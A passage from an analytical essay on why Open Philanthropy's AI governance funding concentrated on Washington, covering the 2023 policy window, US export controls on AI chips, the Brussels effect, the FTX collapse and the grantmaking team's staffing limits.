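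Even at the top of its range of $10 million to $30 million a year, the advocacy post's budget would have been less than a third of what the programme hoped to give annually. The programme gave far less than it hoped, since the grants counted for January 2023 to June 2025 average $31 million a year across all governments. The largest published advocacy grant in that period was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation. More money may have gone out through the Action Fund, but the public figures don't show an advocacy budget of even $10 million a year.

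Open Philanthropy also had reasons besides AI to build up a staff in Washington, since its biosecurity team was setting up an office there at the same time and wanted several new employees to work in the city. Once the office and the contacts existed, each further project in Washington would have been cheaper to run than a first project in Brussels.

### What the leaders wrote in 2025

In a 2025 essay on safety and security, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, who were Open Philanthropy's chief executive and president (Open Philanthropy, 2025), said that they wanted AI safety to remain a bipartisan cause. They thought it a mistake to pull safety into party politics, and they tied this view to "the structure of U.S. government policymaking".

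The reasoning is presumably that a policy backed by only one party may not pass or may not last. Most laws need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, which one party seldom has alone, and a president can cancel a predecessor's orders. But this is advice on how to work in Washington, and it assumes that Washington is the place to work. If anything, it points to a drawback of working there, since a funder has to keep the support of both parties or risk losing what it has paid for.

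Berger and Oehlsen's remarks on regulation don't single out a country either. They wanted rules in proportion to the risk, supported a role for governments in preventing catastrophes and were usually sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. Their examples of helpful proposals for binding rules were two American bills, the bipartisan federal Preserving American Dominance in AI Act and California's SB 53. They also praised the British government's work on safety policies for frontier companies and valued research on international institutions. They gave no example from the European Union. Their scepticism about broad regulation could have made them less enthusiastic about the EU, whose AI Act covers everyday uses such as hiring software as well as frontier models, but they didn't say so.

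The essay's comments on geopolitics give a clearer reason to focus on the United States. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that governments, especially those of the US and China, had begun to prioritise AI competitiveness since ChatGPT's release. They thought it "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries". Since the US leads the democracies in AI, anyone who wants to make AI safe while preserving the democracies' advantage has a strong reason to care about what Washington does.

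It is also a change of emphasis. When Open Philanthropy funded the launch of CSET, its own staff worried that American officials cared too much about technological superiority, and in February 2023 Karnofsky had the same worry about framing AI as a competition. The two positions can be reconciled, because a country that is comfortably ahead has room to slow down for safety, and Muehlhauser had worried in 2020 that regulation might hand the lead to states with lower standards. Still, a funder that wants both caution and a lead will sometimes have to choose, for instance when a licence requirement delays an American model. Berger and Oehlsen didn't explain how they would choose.

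Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an essay for prospective donors, makes the most direct comparison between places. It argues that a policy group's influence depends partly on who funds it, so "a group working on European policy benefits from having identifiably European funders". On this view, a dollar from Good Ventures buys less influence in Brussels than in Washington, even if the two governments matter equally.

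This could help explain why EU-based organisations received only 1.4% of the money counted after 2022, but it doesn't explain why British organisations received 31%, since American money is foreign in Britain too. The essay was also an appeal to other donors, which gave its authors a reason to stress what Good Ventures could not do. They described a similar limit in Washington, where some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". Open Philanthropy was committed to bipartisanship, so it needed other donors to fund some of these groups.

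By then Open Philanthropy was recruiting for Washington again. In its advert for a *(Senior) Policy Advisor*, which closed on 23 October 2025, it said that it wanted to "substantially expand" its US AI policy work and that staff capacity was the main constraint. A new adviser who chose to work on grants would direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year, the same range as in 2023. The funder still preferred Washington after a change of president, but the policies it wanted there had become milder. Its first goals were to make frontier AI companies more transparent, set security standards for their systems, test those systems for national security risks and strengthen institutions that could respond. They did not include licences or emergency shutdowns, both of which were on Muehlhauser's list in 2023. In 2026 the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, advertised for what it called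 a founding team of AI policy grantmakers, who would allocate tens of millions of dollars a year.

### Was 2023 a policy window?

People often explain a move into Washington by saying that Washington had suddenly become ready to act. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of a policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people in and around the federal government about health and transport. He described three largely independent streams. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a crisis or a striking event. In the second, specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone asks for them. In the third, politics changes through elections, new appointments and shifts in the public mood.

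A window opens when a new problem or a political change makes officials receptive. Advocates can then offer a ready proposal as a solution to the problem officials want to solve. The window seldom stays open long, because officials turn to something else, feel they have already acted, or find that nobody has a workable proposal. A funder who accepts this account should pay for research and training before the window opens, and for advocacy while it is open. CSET and the fellowships fit the advice to prepare early, and the advocacy post of autumn 2023 fits the advice to fund advocacy during the window.

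Open Philanthropy did not appeal to Kingdon in any of its 2023 documents. The closest it came was Muehlhauser's remark in April that the political landscape "sometimes shifts rapidly and unexpectedly", which he thought people had recently seen. The explanation based on Kingdon is therefore an inference, but it can be tested against the timing of events that year.

| Date in 2023 | Government | Event |
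|---|---|---|
| 29 March | UK | Ministers propose to leave AI to existing regulators |
| 24 April | UK | Ministers announce £100 million for a taskforce on frontier models |
| 16 May | US | OpenAI's Sam Altman testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 14 June | EU | The European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act |
| 21 June | US | Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer sets out his plan for AI legislation |
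| 21 July | US | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 13 September | US | Schumer holds the first of nine AI Insight Forums |
| 30 October | US | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| 1–2 November | UK | Governments meet at the Bletchley Park summit |
| 8 December | EU | Negotiators reach a deal on the AI Act |

Washington fits Kingdon's description well. ChatGPT had made AI a public concern, and Senate leader Chuck Schumer had taken up the subject himself. A month after Muehlhauser published his ideas, Altman told senators that he favoured one of them, a licensing agency for the most capable models. Schumer gave his June speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had once funded. The Lowdown Blog (2023) reported in August that he had told people calling for action, "I hear you loud and clear".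 Senators then met company heads, researchers and campaigners behind closed doors at the Insight Forums.

Detailed proposals were scarcer. The Lowdown Blog called AI policy "pretty virgin terrain in DC" and found that leaders mostly offered broad ideas and requests for further study. It is a minor source, but Schumer's decision to spend the autumn holding forums also suggests that leaders lacked detailed proposals. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the politics were in place, but the proposals were missing. That made a list of twelve policies useful, along with people who could turn them into legislative text.

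In the voluntary commitments, the seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to test their systems before release, with some testing by outsiders, and to protect their models from theft. Both promises resemble items on Muehlhauser's list, but that doesn't prove he influenced them, since he had described none of his ideas as original. In April, a reader of the copy of the list posted by Lizka had suggested that a handshake agreement among a few leading companies might achieve nearly as much as a law. The White House in effect tried that first. It took three months, far less than a statute would have needed, but the promises had no legal force, and a company could break them without facing a penalty written for the purpose.

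The policy window doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy preferred Washington, because other governments had windows too. Britain had created its taskforce before Altman testified, and it had no law on frontier AI, so proposals were as scarce in London as in Washington. The EU was further along than either and was the only one of the three about to pass a comprehensive law. Its negotiators argued over the rules for general-purpose models, the part closest to Open Philanthropy's concerns, until the December deal. New money might therefore still have had an effect there, even if the rest of the text was largely settled by 2023 and everything was still open in Washington.

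Open Philanthropy already gave 97% of its AI governance funding to the US in 2022, so its original reasons for favouring Washington must also predate 2023, when Washington took up AI.

A limited period of receptiveness in Washington could still explain the timing of the growth, but the evidence is mixed. The advocacy post fits this explanation, because it appeared in the same month as the first Insight Forum. Recorded funding for US-based organisations, however, fell slightly in 2023, when Washington was most receptive, and rose only in 2024 and the first half of 2025. Some delay is natural, because grants take months to investigate and the team was small. Earlier multi-year grants also meant many grantees already had money to spend in 2023. But a funder whose main aim was to use this period would have wanted the new money to arrive before it ended.

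Muehlhauser's point about where the leading companies are located applied as much in 2019 as in 2023, and it would hold even in a year when Congress had no interest in AI. Its strength depends on what the federal government can do to those companies and their chip suppliers that other governments can't.

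## How much control over frontier AI does US jurisdiction give?

The federal government has three powers over frontier AI. It can regulate American companies, for instance by requiring a licence to train a large model. It can deny chips to companies in other countries. It can set an example that other governments copy. These powers affect different companies, and one can weaken while another grows, though people who argue for working in Washington often treat them as a single power.

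### Where the companies and the chips are

In 2023 the best-known frontier companies were all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google did part of its research in London, at Google DeepMind, which gave Britain some control over it, but its parent company was in California. All five were still American in 2026, but by then Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were much closer behind them.

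Stanford University's annual AI Index counts the notable models each country produces. Fudan University's summary of the index lists 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023. For 2025, The Next Web (2026) reports 50 and 30. The American share of the two countries' combined total fell from 80% to 63%. Because the count gives every notable model the same weight, it is a better measure of how many companies can build a good model than of who has the best one.

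For the best models, the index uses scores from Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 led with more than 1,300 points, according to Fortune (2026). By March 2026 an Anthropic model led its best Chinese rival by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the index. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the leader had 1,500 points, 2.7% would be about 40 points, and under the rating formula used in chess it would win about 56% of comparisons with that rival. This lead is small, but the scores measure which answers people prefer, and the gap could be wider on long or difficult tasks.

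DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy. A US licensing law could stop American companies from offering such a model to customers, but it couldn't stop DeepSeek from training one or recall copies people had already downloaded. The 2.7% figure covers all Chinese models, so the best one with published weights was at least that far behind.

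US companies account for a much larger share of the world's AI compute than of its AI models, and their share of compute has grown. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, but that figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

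Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts compute by location instead, and estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smuggling probably explains most of the difference between that 10% and China's 5% in the previous count. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would add about three percentage points to China's share, given that Google's chips, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, made up roughly a quarter of the world's total.

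Private investment in AI is also concentrated in the United States, which received $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China. California alone received $218 billion, so if the companies' location is a reason to work on policy in Washington, it is also a reason to work on it in Sacramento.

### Who controls each stage of the chip supply chain

Engineers design a processor with specialised software and send the design to a factory. The factory coats a thin slice of silicon, uses ultraviolet light to print a pattern on it, and etches the pattern to form transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The process can take two months and thousands of steps. The finished processor goes into a package next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it computing.

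| Stage | Main suppliers of leading AI chips | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | US |
| Design software | Cadence and other mainly American firms | US |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, ASM International, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Netherlands, Japan, US |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |

The United States is strongest at the start of this chain. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI. But TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. American factories made only 12% of the world's semiconductors in 2022 and none of the most advanced, according to a law-journal note, *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023).

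The narrowest chokepoint is in the Netherlands, where ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. A factory without them can use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print each layer in several passes, but this yields fewer chips at a higher cost. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to work this way. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade, while TSMC plans to begin 1.6-nanometre production by 2028.

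### How the October 2022 controls reach foreign companies

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced controls meant to keep advanced chips, and the means of making them, out of China. The department issued the controls as an "interim final rule" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022), which let it put parts into effect at once and ask for comments afterwards. Congress didn't have to vote, because a 2018 law had already given the executive branch broad authority over exports.

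Much of the rule is ordinary export control. An American company needs a licence to send certain chips, supercomputers or chipmaking machines to China. Americans also need a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the work involves no American goods. Many American executives and engineers in China's chip industry resigned or lost their posts after the announcement.

The foreign direct product rule also covers goods that have never been in the United States. Under the 2022 version, the Commerce Department could require a licence for a foreign-made chip, supercomputer or chipmaking machine bound for China if the item, or the equipment that made it, was the direct product of specified American technology or software.

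Suppose a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip in Shanghai and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. If the factory uses machines that are products of the specified American technology, it needs Washington's permission to deliver the order, even though the buyer, the seller and the chip are all foreign. The factory has a strong reason to ask, since it would struggle to replace its American machines and software.

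The Commerce Department had tried this in 2020 against a single customer, the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In 2022 it applied the method to all of China. Even TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix needed American licences for their operations there, which the department granted for one year. China's imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40% in November 2022.

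### Why Washington had to persuade the Dutch and the Japanese

The rule covered only products with some American contribution, which left a gap. ASML and ASM International in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan were skilled enough that they might have built machines without American technology and sold them to China legally. American companies would then have lost their Chinese customers, and China could still have made its own advanced chips.

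Washington had consulted its allies but acted without them, which *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls a "major diplomatic gamble". The Dutch and the Japanese feared that competitors would replace them in China and that they would eventually lose their technological edge because of the lost sales, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*. The Dutch already blocked sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China, so the argument was mostly about deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

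The three governments reached a deal in January 2023. In June the Netherlands issued a regulation that would require licences for more kinds of machine, and Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment that year under a 1949 trade law. Muehlhauser cited the controls as a model for global regulation in April, before the Dutch government had issued its rule.

It is also doubtful that the United States persuaded the Netherlands to adopt export controls. In *US-Dutch 'deal' on export controls reeks of coercion*, the Dutch technology journalist Paul van Gerven (2023) argued that the Netherlands had little choice, because the United States was ready to impose powerful measures on its own if the talks failed. If he is right, the Dutch followed Washington under pressure, and the episode is a poor model for winning over other countries.

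The allies could not easily have led the effort themselves. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* surveys their laws and finds that none has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Most of their controls grew out of international agreements on weapons. Adding an item to one of the main control lists requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. A campaign in The Hague could therefore affect what ASML sells, but it could hardly produce a rule that binds factories in Taiwan. This is one of the better arguments for focusing on Washington, though it applies only to denying access to chips.

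### What denying chips has achieved

Chinese companies built strong models despite the controls. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the H800, a chip for China that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Commerce Department concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training AI and restricted them in October 2023. By then Chinese companies had bought many of them, and DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally allow.

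The controls have done more to limit the amount of compute in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip output. With only Chinese-made memory, that output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. China has found foreign parts hard to replace, but Huawei still obtained them despite Washington's years of effort to cut it off.

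A country with about a tenth of the world's AI compute has produced models close to the best on at least one measure. The controls offer limited protection if a funder fears that someone will train and publish one dangerous model, but they matter more if the concern is which country can run AI on the largest scale or run the most experiments.

The government's purpose also differed from Open Philanthropy's. Weeks before the announcement, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The rule dealt with weapons, surveillance and military planning, and didn't require anyone to make a model safer. The government wanted to preserve its technological superiority, which Open Philanthropy's staff already thought officials cared about too much.

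In a footnote to the list that Lizka reposted, Muehlhauser described another possible use for the controls. He wrote that the restrictions on chipmaking machines help preserve a single supply chain, and that governments could later attach risk-reducing measures to it. For example, if every advanced chip comes from the same few factories, a security feature required in those chips would reach every large developer. But the controls also give China a reason to build a separate supply chain, and if it succeeds, the feature would reach only developers outside China. Epoch's figures suggest that China is still some way from succeeding.

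### How the three powers compare

| Power | Whom it binds | Who in Washington must act | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating companies at home | American developers | Congress, for a lasting licensing system | Strong models from other countries |
| Denying chips | Foreign buyers and their suppliers | The Commerce Department, under existing law | Smuggling, rented compute, foreign substitutes |
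| Setting an example | Nobody, unless they choose to follow | Whoever adopts the policy | Other governments' different interests |

Muehlhauser's remark about the location of the leading companies mainly concerns domestic regulation, which is very powerful within its limits. A federal licence could govern how OpenAI trains a model, how it protects the weights and whether it may release the result, wherever its customers are. Moving the computers abroad wouldn't easily free a company from US control. The American companies involved in plans for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi would still answer to US law, and Washington could attach conditions to the export of the chips.

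A US licensing law would nonetheless have covered a larger share of the frontier in 2023 than in 2026, because China now has more companies that can build strong models. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has also fallen, by 89% since 2017 according to Stanford HAI. The country still has more AI scholars than any other, but its position depends partly on people who can choose to work elsewhere.

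Denying chips needs no new law, which makes it easier both to start and to stop. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the powerful H200 chip to China (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). So if a funder helps obtain an export control, the same president or the next one can trade it away. A statute is much harder to pass but would probably last longer.

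The evidence that other countries would follow America's example is the weakest, since the main precedent involved a good deal of pressure. An American law might still give other governments a tested text to work from, and companies that already complied with it would have less reason to fight a similar law elsewhere. But laws that begin in Europe have the same advantages.

### The Brussels effect

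Europe has few frontier AI companies but many of their customers. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through markets to the rest of the world. In her account, this happens when the European market is too large for a company to give up and European regulators are both strict and capable. The rules must also protect people who stay in Europe, so that a company can't escape them by moving its offices. Finally, making one product for everyone must be cheaper or easier than making a separate version for Europe.

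Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (GovAI, 2022) applied this idea to AI and distinguished two versions. A "de facto" effect occurs when companies change the products they sell outside Europe, and a "de jure" effect occurs when other governments adopt similar laws. Siegmann and Anderljung considered both likely for parts of the EU's AI rules. They also expected the Brussels effect to be stronger than any "Washington effect" and concluded that getting the European rules right could matter worldwide.

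That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's plan for the United States to move first and bring others along. An organisation that his programme funded had published it eight months before his list. If Siegmann and Anderljung were right, the location of the companies was a weaker reason to prefer Washington than it seemed, because the EU could require the same companies to follow its rules if they wanted to sell to Europeans.

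Their main evidence was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which changed products in several non-EU countries and influenced other governments' laws. The high cost of training a frontier model gives some further support, because a company would rather train one model than two. A European rule about how to train or test that model would therefore tend to benefit users everywhere. A rule about labels or particular features would spread less, since a company can switch those on only for Europeans.

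There is good reason to doubt that the comparison with privacy holds for catastrophic risks. A rule that depends on sales has little force over a model that a company uses only internally, or sells in America for a year before offering it in Europe. Some of the risks that worried Open Philanthropy could arise before any European release, or even during training. US law can apply to a company at those stages whether or not it has sold the model.

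The EU also has limited power over chips. It can't require its members to control exports of semiconductor technology, as CSIS explains, and the Dutch government used its own authority to restrict exports of ASML's machines. A funder who wanted to influence Europe's most important chokepoint would have had to work in The Hague as well as Brussels.

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, when the European law was still a proposal. The law's effect on American companies would depend on its final text and on enforcement. But the EU was moving toward passing its law, while the American licensing system had only been suggested. In 2023 the US had more legal authority over the frontier companies, but the EU was closer to using the authority it had.

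### Why a strong government can be a poor target for a grant

Open Philanthropy's grants don't follow the chip supply chain. None of those counted after 2022 went to an organisation based in Japan, Taiwan or South Korea, and organisations in the EU received very little. If control over compute had been the main reason for the programme's choices, it would probably have funded at least some work in the countries that make the machines, processors and memory. Open Philanthropy may have thought it cheaper to let Washington press those governments, but it didn't make that argument publicly.

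The larger problem is that a powerful government can be very hard to influence. Suppose the American government has ten times the power of the Dutch government, so a good American rule would be worth 100 units of some social benefit and a good Dutch rule 10. A grant that raises the chance of the American rule by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.1 units. If the same money would raise the chance of the Dutch rule by two percentage points, it would be worth 0.2 units there. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

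The October 2022 controls also leave open whether Washington would regulate frontier models at home. The administration already wanted those controls and imposed them using powers it already had, and they mostly hurt a foreign rival. Licensing frontier models would require Congress to restrict some of the country's most valuable companies at home, against opponents who could easily outspend any foundation. Jurisdiction is a good guide to where a success would matter most, but the odds of success depend on the opposition, on officials' willingness to act, and on whether the funder can find people able to do the work.

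## Did the FTX collapse and a small staff narrow the choice?

Washington's power over the frontier companies is a reason to value it, but two other explanations for the grants don't depend on its merits. One is that money for work on catastrophic risks became scarce at the end of 2022, so Open Philanthropy had to be choosier. The other is that its AI governance team was too small to look far beyond the institutions it knew. Both explanations start from facts that Open Philanthropy's staff stated publicly, but outsiders have to infer that either shortage led to the focus on Washington.

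The table breaks the two explanations into links. A link is "stated" if staff drew it themselves, "documented" if a published rule shows it, and "inferred" if it is only a reading of the evidence.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| FTX's collapse and falling assets led to a higher standard for grants | Stated |
| The loss of a large funder made each remaining dollar more valuable | Stated |
| Scarcer money favoured Washington over Brussels | Inferred |
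| Too few staff meant turning down possible grants | Stated |
| The standard for grants took staff time into account | Documented |
| Too few staff favoured large grants to known institutions | Inferred |
| Too few staff favoured Washington over Brussels | Inferred |

### What the FTX Future Fund gave

The Future Fund was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded and ran. When the fund launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and thought it could in principle give up to $1 billion. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Outsiders with budgets to give away, called "regrantors", had chosen 168 of them. By September the fund's commitments had reached $210 million, including $50 million through regrantors, according to ChainCatcher's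 *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022).

By June, the Future Fund had made 76 AI grants worth $20 million, or 15% of its grant money. The fund didn't separate governance from technical research, so the governance share is unknown. If AI's share was still 15% in September, the fund had by then promised about $32 million for both kinds of work. Open Philanthropy's recorded AI governance grants totaled $14.3 million in 2022. The Future Fund could therefore have been about as large a funder of AI governance as Open Philanthropy, or a much smaller one if most of its AI money went to technical research.

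The fund did not keep many of these promises, since it seems to have paid out only about $90 million. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) explained that they could no longer process grants and doubted the legitimacy of the business funding them. Some grantees had already made plans that relied on money they never received.

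Open Philanthropy had taken no money from FTX, but it had planned on FTX's Future Fund eventually giving tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks, as Berger (2024) acknowledged in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. Without that money, its estimate of future philanthropic funding for the field fell by more than half. Most of the loss was therefore money that Open Philanthropy had expected in later years, and only a small part was grants already under way.

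### How far Good Ventures' assets fell

The money available to Open Philanthropy also fell by about half during 2022. By March 2024 it had recovered half of the loss and was about 25% below its level at the end of 2021. Berger attributed much of the swing to the share price of Facebook's parent company, Meta, whose stock Moskovitz was gradually selling.

Open Philanthropy's grant recommendations nonetheless grew from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, according to Berger in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. By early 2024 the annual figure was above $750 million. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* likewise shows little correlation between Open Philanthropy's spending and Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's wealth. Moskovitz thought Bloomberg's estimate was close, except that it missed about $3 billion in foundation assets.

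The largest cut was to global health. Open Philanthropy gave $350 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022 and decided in 2023 to scale this back to $100 million a year. Although money was tighter, it aimed to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks, which included AI governance, over the next few years if it could find good enough grants.

### How the standard for grants changed

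In the week that FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" portfolio, which covered AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Karnofsky, who announced the pause, said the standard for grants should rise because Open Philanthropy's capital had fallen, more projects would now be asking it for money, and the number of people working on these problems was still growing. Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments, and staff could still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to pass a higher standard.

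The pause lasted until about the end of December, so it was in force when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Karnofsky described what replaced it in Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants they had made over the previous 18 months, and he merged their rankings into one list, mostly deferring to their judgement. The list also included some grants by FTX's funders. He then divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier.

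To decide what Open Philanthropy could afford, Karnofsky estimated how much it could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. With investment returns of 5% a year after inflation, a funder that spends 8% of its starting capital every year runs out after about 20 years. A funder spending 5.5% runs out after about 50 years, and one spending slightly under 5% never does. Karnofsky chose a level from which spending could roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace, which implies spending about 4% of capital a year. At a 5% return, the capital would have kept growing. The shortage therefore came from long-range planning, and Open Philanthropy still had money to give in 2023.

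Under the new standard, staff could fund anything in the top four tiers. They could also fund the fifth tier under certain conditions, including that a grant not take too much time to investigate. About 40% of the money from the previous 18 months would have qualified for the top four tiers, and about 70% for the top five. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% of it would have met the new standard.

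### Does scarcity favour Washington over Brussels?

The collapse of FTX removed one large funder, so the choices of the other, Open Philanthropy, mattered more. If Open Philanthropy ignored Brussels, a group there had fewer places left to ask for money. This explains why Open Philanthropy's preference for Washington had larger effects, but not why it had that preference.

Berger described a rule of thumb that helps test whether scarce funding could have caused the concentration on Washington. Where staff lack better data, they assume that returns to funding are logarithmic, so the next dollar does twice as much good when a field's funding halves. Suppose that Washington matters four times as much as Brussels. If a funder spends W dollars in Washington and B dollars in Brussels, the next dollar is worth 4/W in Washington and 1/B in Brussels. The best split makes these equal, so W is four times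 B. A funder with $20 million should then spend $16 million in Washington and $4 million in Brussels. With $10 million, it should spend $8 million and $2 million, which is the same ratio.

The ratio could change if projects need a minimum amount to be worth starting. With only $4 million to divide, the same funder would set aside $800,000 for Brussels, and might drop Brussels altogether if that was too little to run a useful organisation. Open Philanthropy was well above that level, with recorded AI governance grants averaging $31 million a year from 2023. A four-to-one split would have sent about $6 million a year to Brussels, but organisations based in the EU received $1.1 million over two and a half years.

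A higher standard could also have cut European grants if they happened to rank lower. Berger thought a small change in the standard would have little effect on catastrophic-risk grants, because the good ones were far above it and the bad ones far below. But the change in January 2023 was large enough to put between 30% and 60% of past spending in doubt. Readers of Karnofsky's announcement asked for the full ranking, but he said he couldn't give much public detail about where the line fell. Outsiders therefore can't check whether projects in Brussels were below it.

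The AI governance programme had already supported GovAI in Britain and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung in Berlin, so one of those readers was wrong to believe that the longtermist teams had never funded policy work outside the United States. Another reader pointed to a small biosecurity grant in Australia. But someone who followed the grants closely had noticed the tilt towards America within weeks of the pause, before the new standard could have had much effect.

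The grant totals also count against the theory. The US share was 97% in 2022, when the Future Fund was giving freely for most of the year and Open Philanthropy's standard for grants was lower. The share fell steadily afterwards. If scarcity had pushed money towards Washington, it should have risen or at least held steady.

Berger did not connect the shortage to Washington in his reviews of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy helped some organisations that had lost their FTX money, but Berger named no Washington think tank among them. He explained that work on AI risk had become more promising because of new legislation, international meetings and the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Japan. The closest thing to a link is the later advice to donors that European policy groups benefit from having European funders. That advice is about who the donor is, and would apply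 however much money Good Ventures had.

### The funders that remained

No other funder in the field worked on Open Philanthropy's scale. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes grants on AI and other long-term risks, recommended $13.0 million between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *April 2023*. It paid out $12.16 million of this in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant to CNAS alone equalled almost two-thirds of what the fund recommended over those 16 months. The fund could support a researcher for a while but could hardly have founded a think tank in Brussels or Washington.

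In December 2023, some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmakers launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which is only for AI. ARM Fund's *Grants* lists examples of the team's earlier awards, including two years of support for a GovAI researcher to survey experts and the public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants, supported an AI policy fellowship for graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley. These projects are closer to academic research than to lobbying.

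Open Philanthropy began to work seriously with other donors in 2024, and they supplied about 15% of what it raised or directed that year, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). The largest joint fund, at $104 million, was for reducing lead poisoning. The imbalance in AI may not last. In September 2026 Berger predicted that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Many of the new donors would presumably have made their money from companies that Washington may want to regulate, which would make them awkward allies for some of the groups that Open Philanthropy funds.

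By 2025 Good Ventures' money was clearly not what limited the programme. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy had passed on Good Ventures' plan to keep increasing its giving in existing areas, while leaving a few that made up less than 5% of its grants. In March 2025 Berger was asking whether to advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster" on AI risks. He thought the answer depended largely on whether his staff could find enough good grants.

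### Why the team was so small

In October 2023, Muehlhauser explained the staff shortage while answering job applicants' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had led the AI governance grantmaking since about 2019. For several years he was unsure what the strategy should be, and priorities changed so quickly that he thought it risky to hire people for jobs that might soon disappear. He said this had been a mistake and that he should have started enlarging the team by 2021 at the latest (Cotra and colleagues).

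The doubts that made him cautious about grants in 2020 had also made him cautious about hiring. By 2022 he had so much to do that he felt he had to hire anyway. He recruited Alex Lawsen, Trevor Levin and Julian Hazell through two private hiring rounds. Even with three new colleagues, he wrote, the team was "turning down opportunities for lack of bandwidth constantly".

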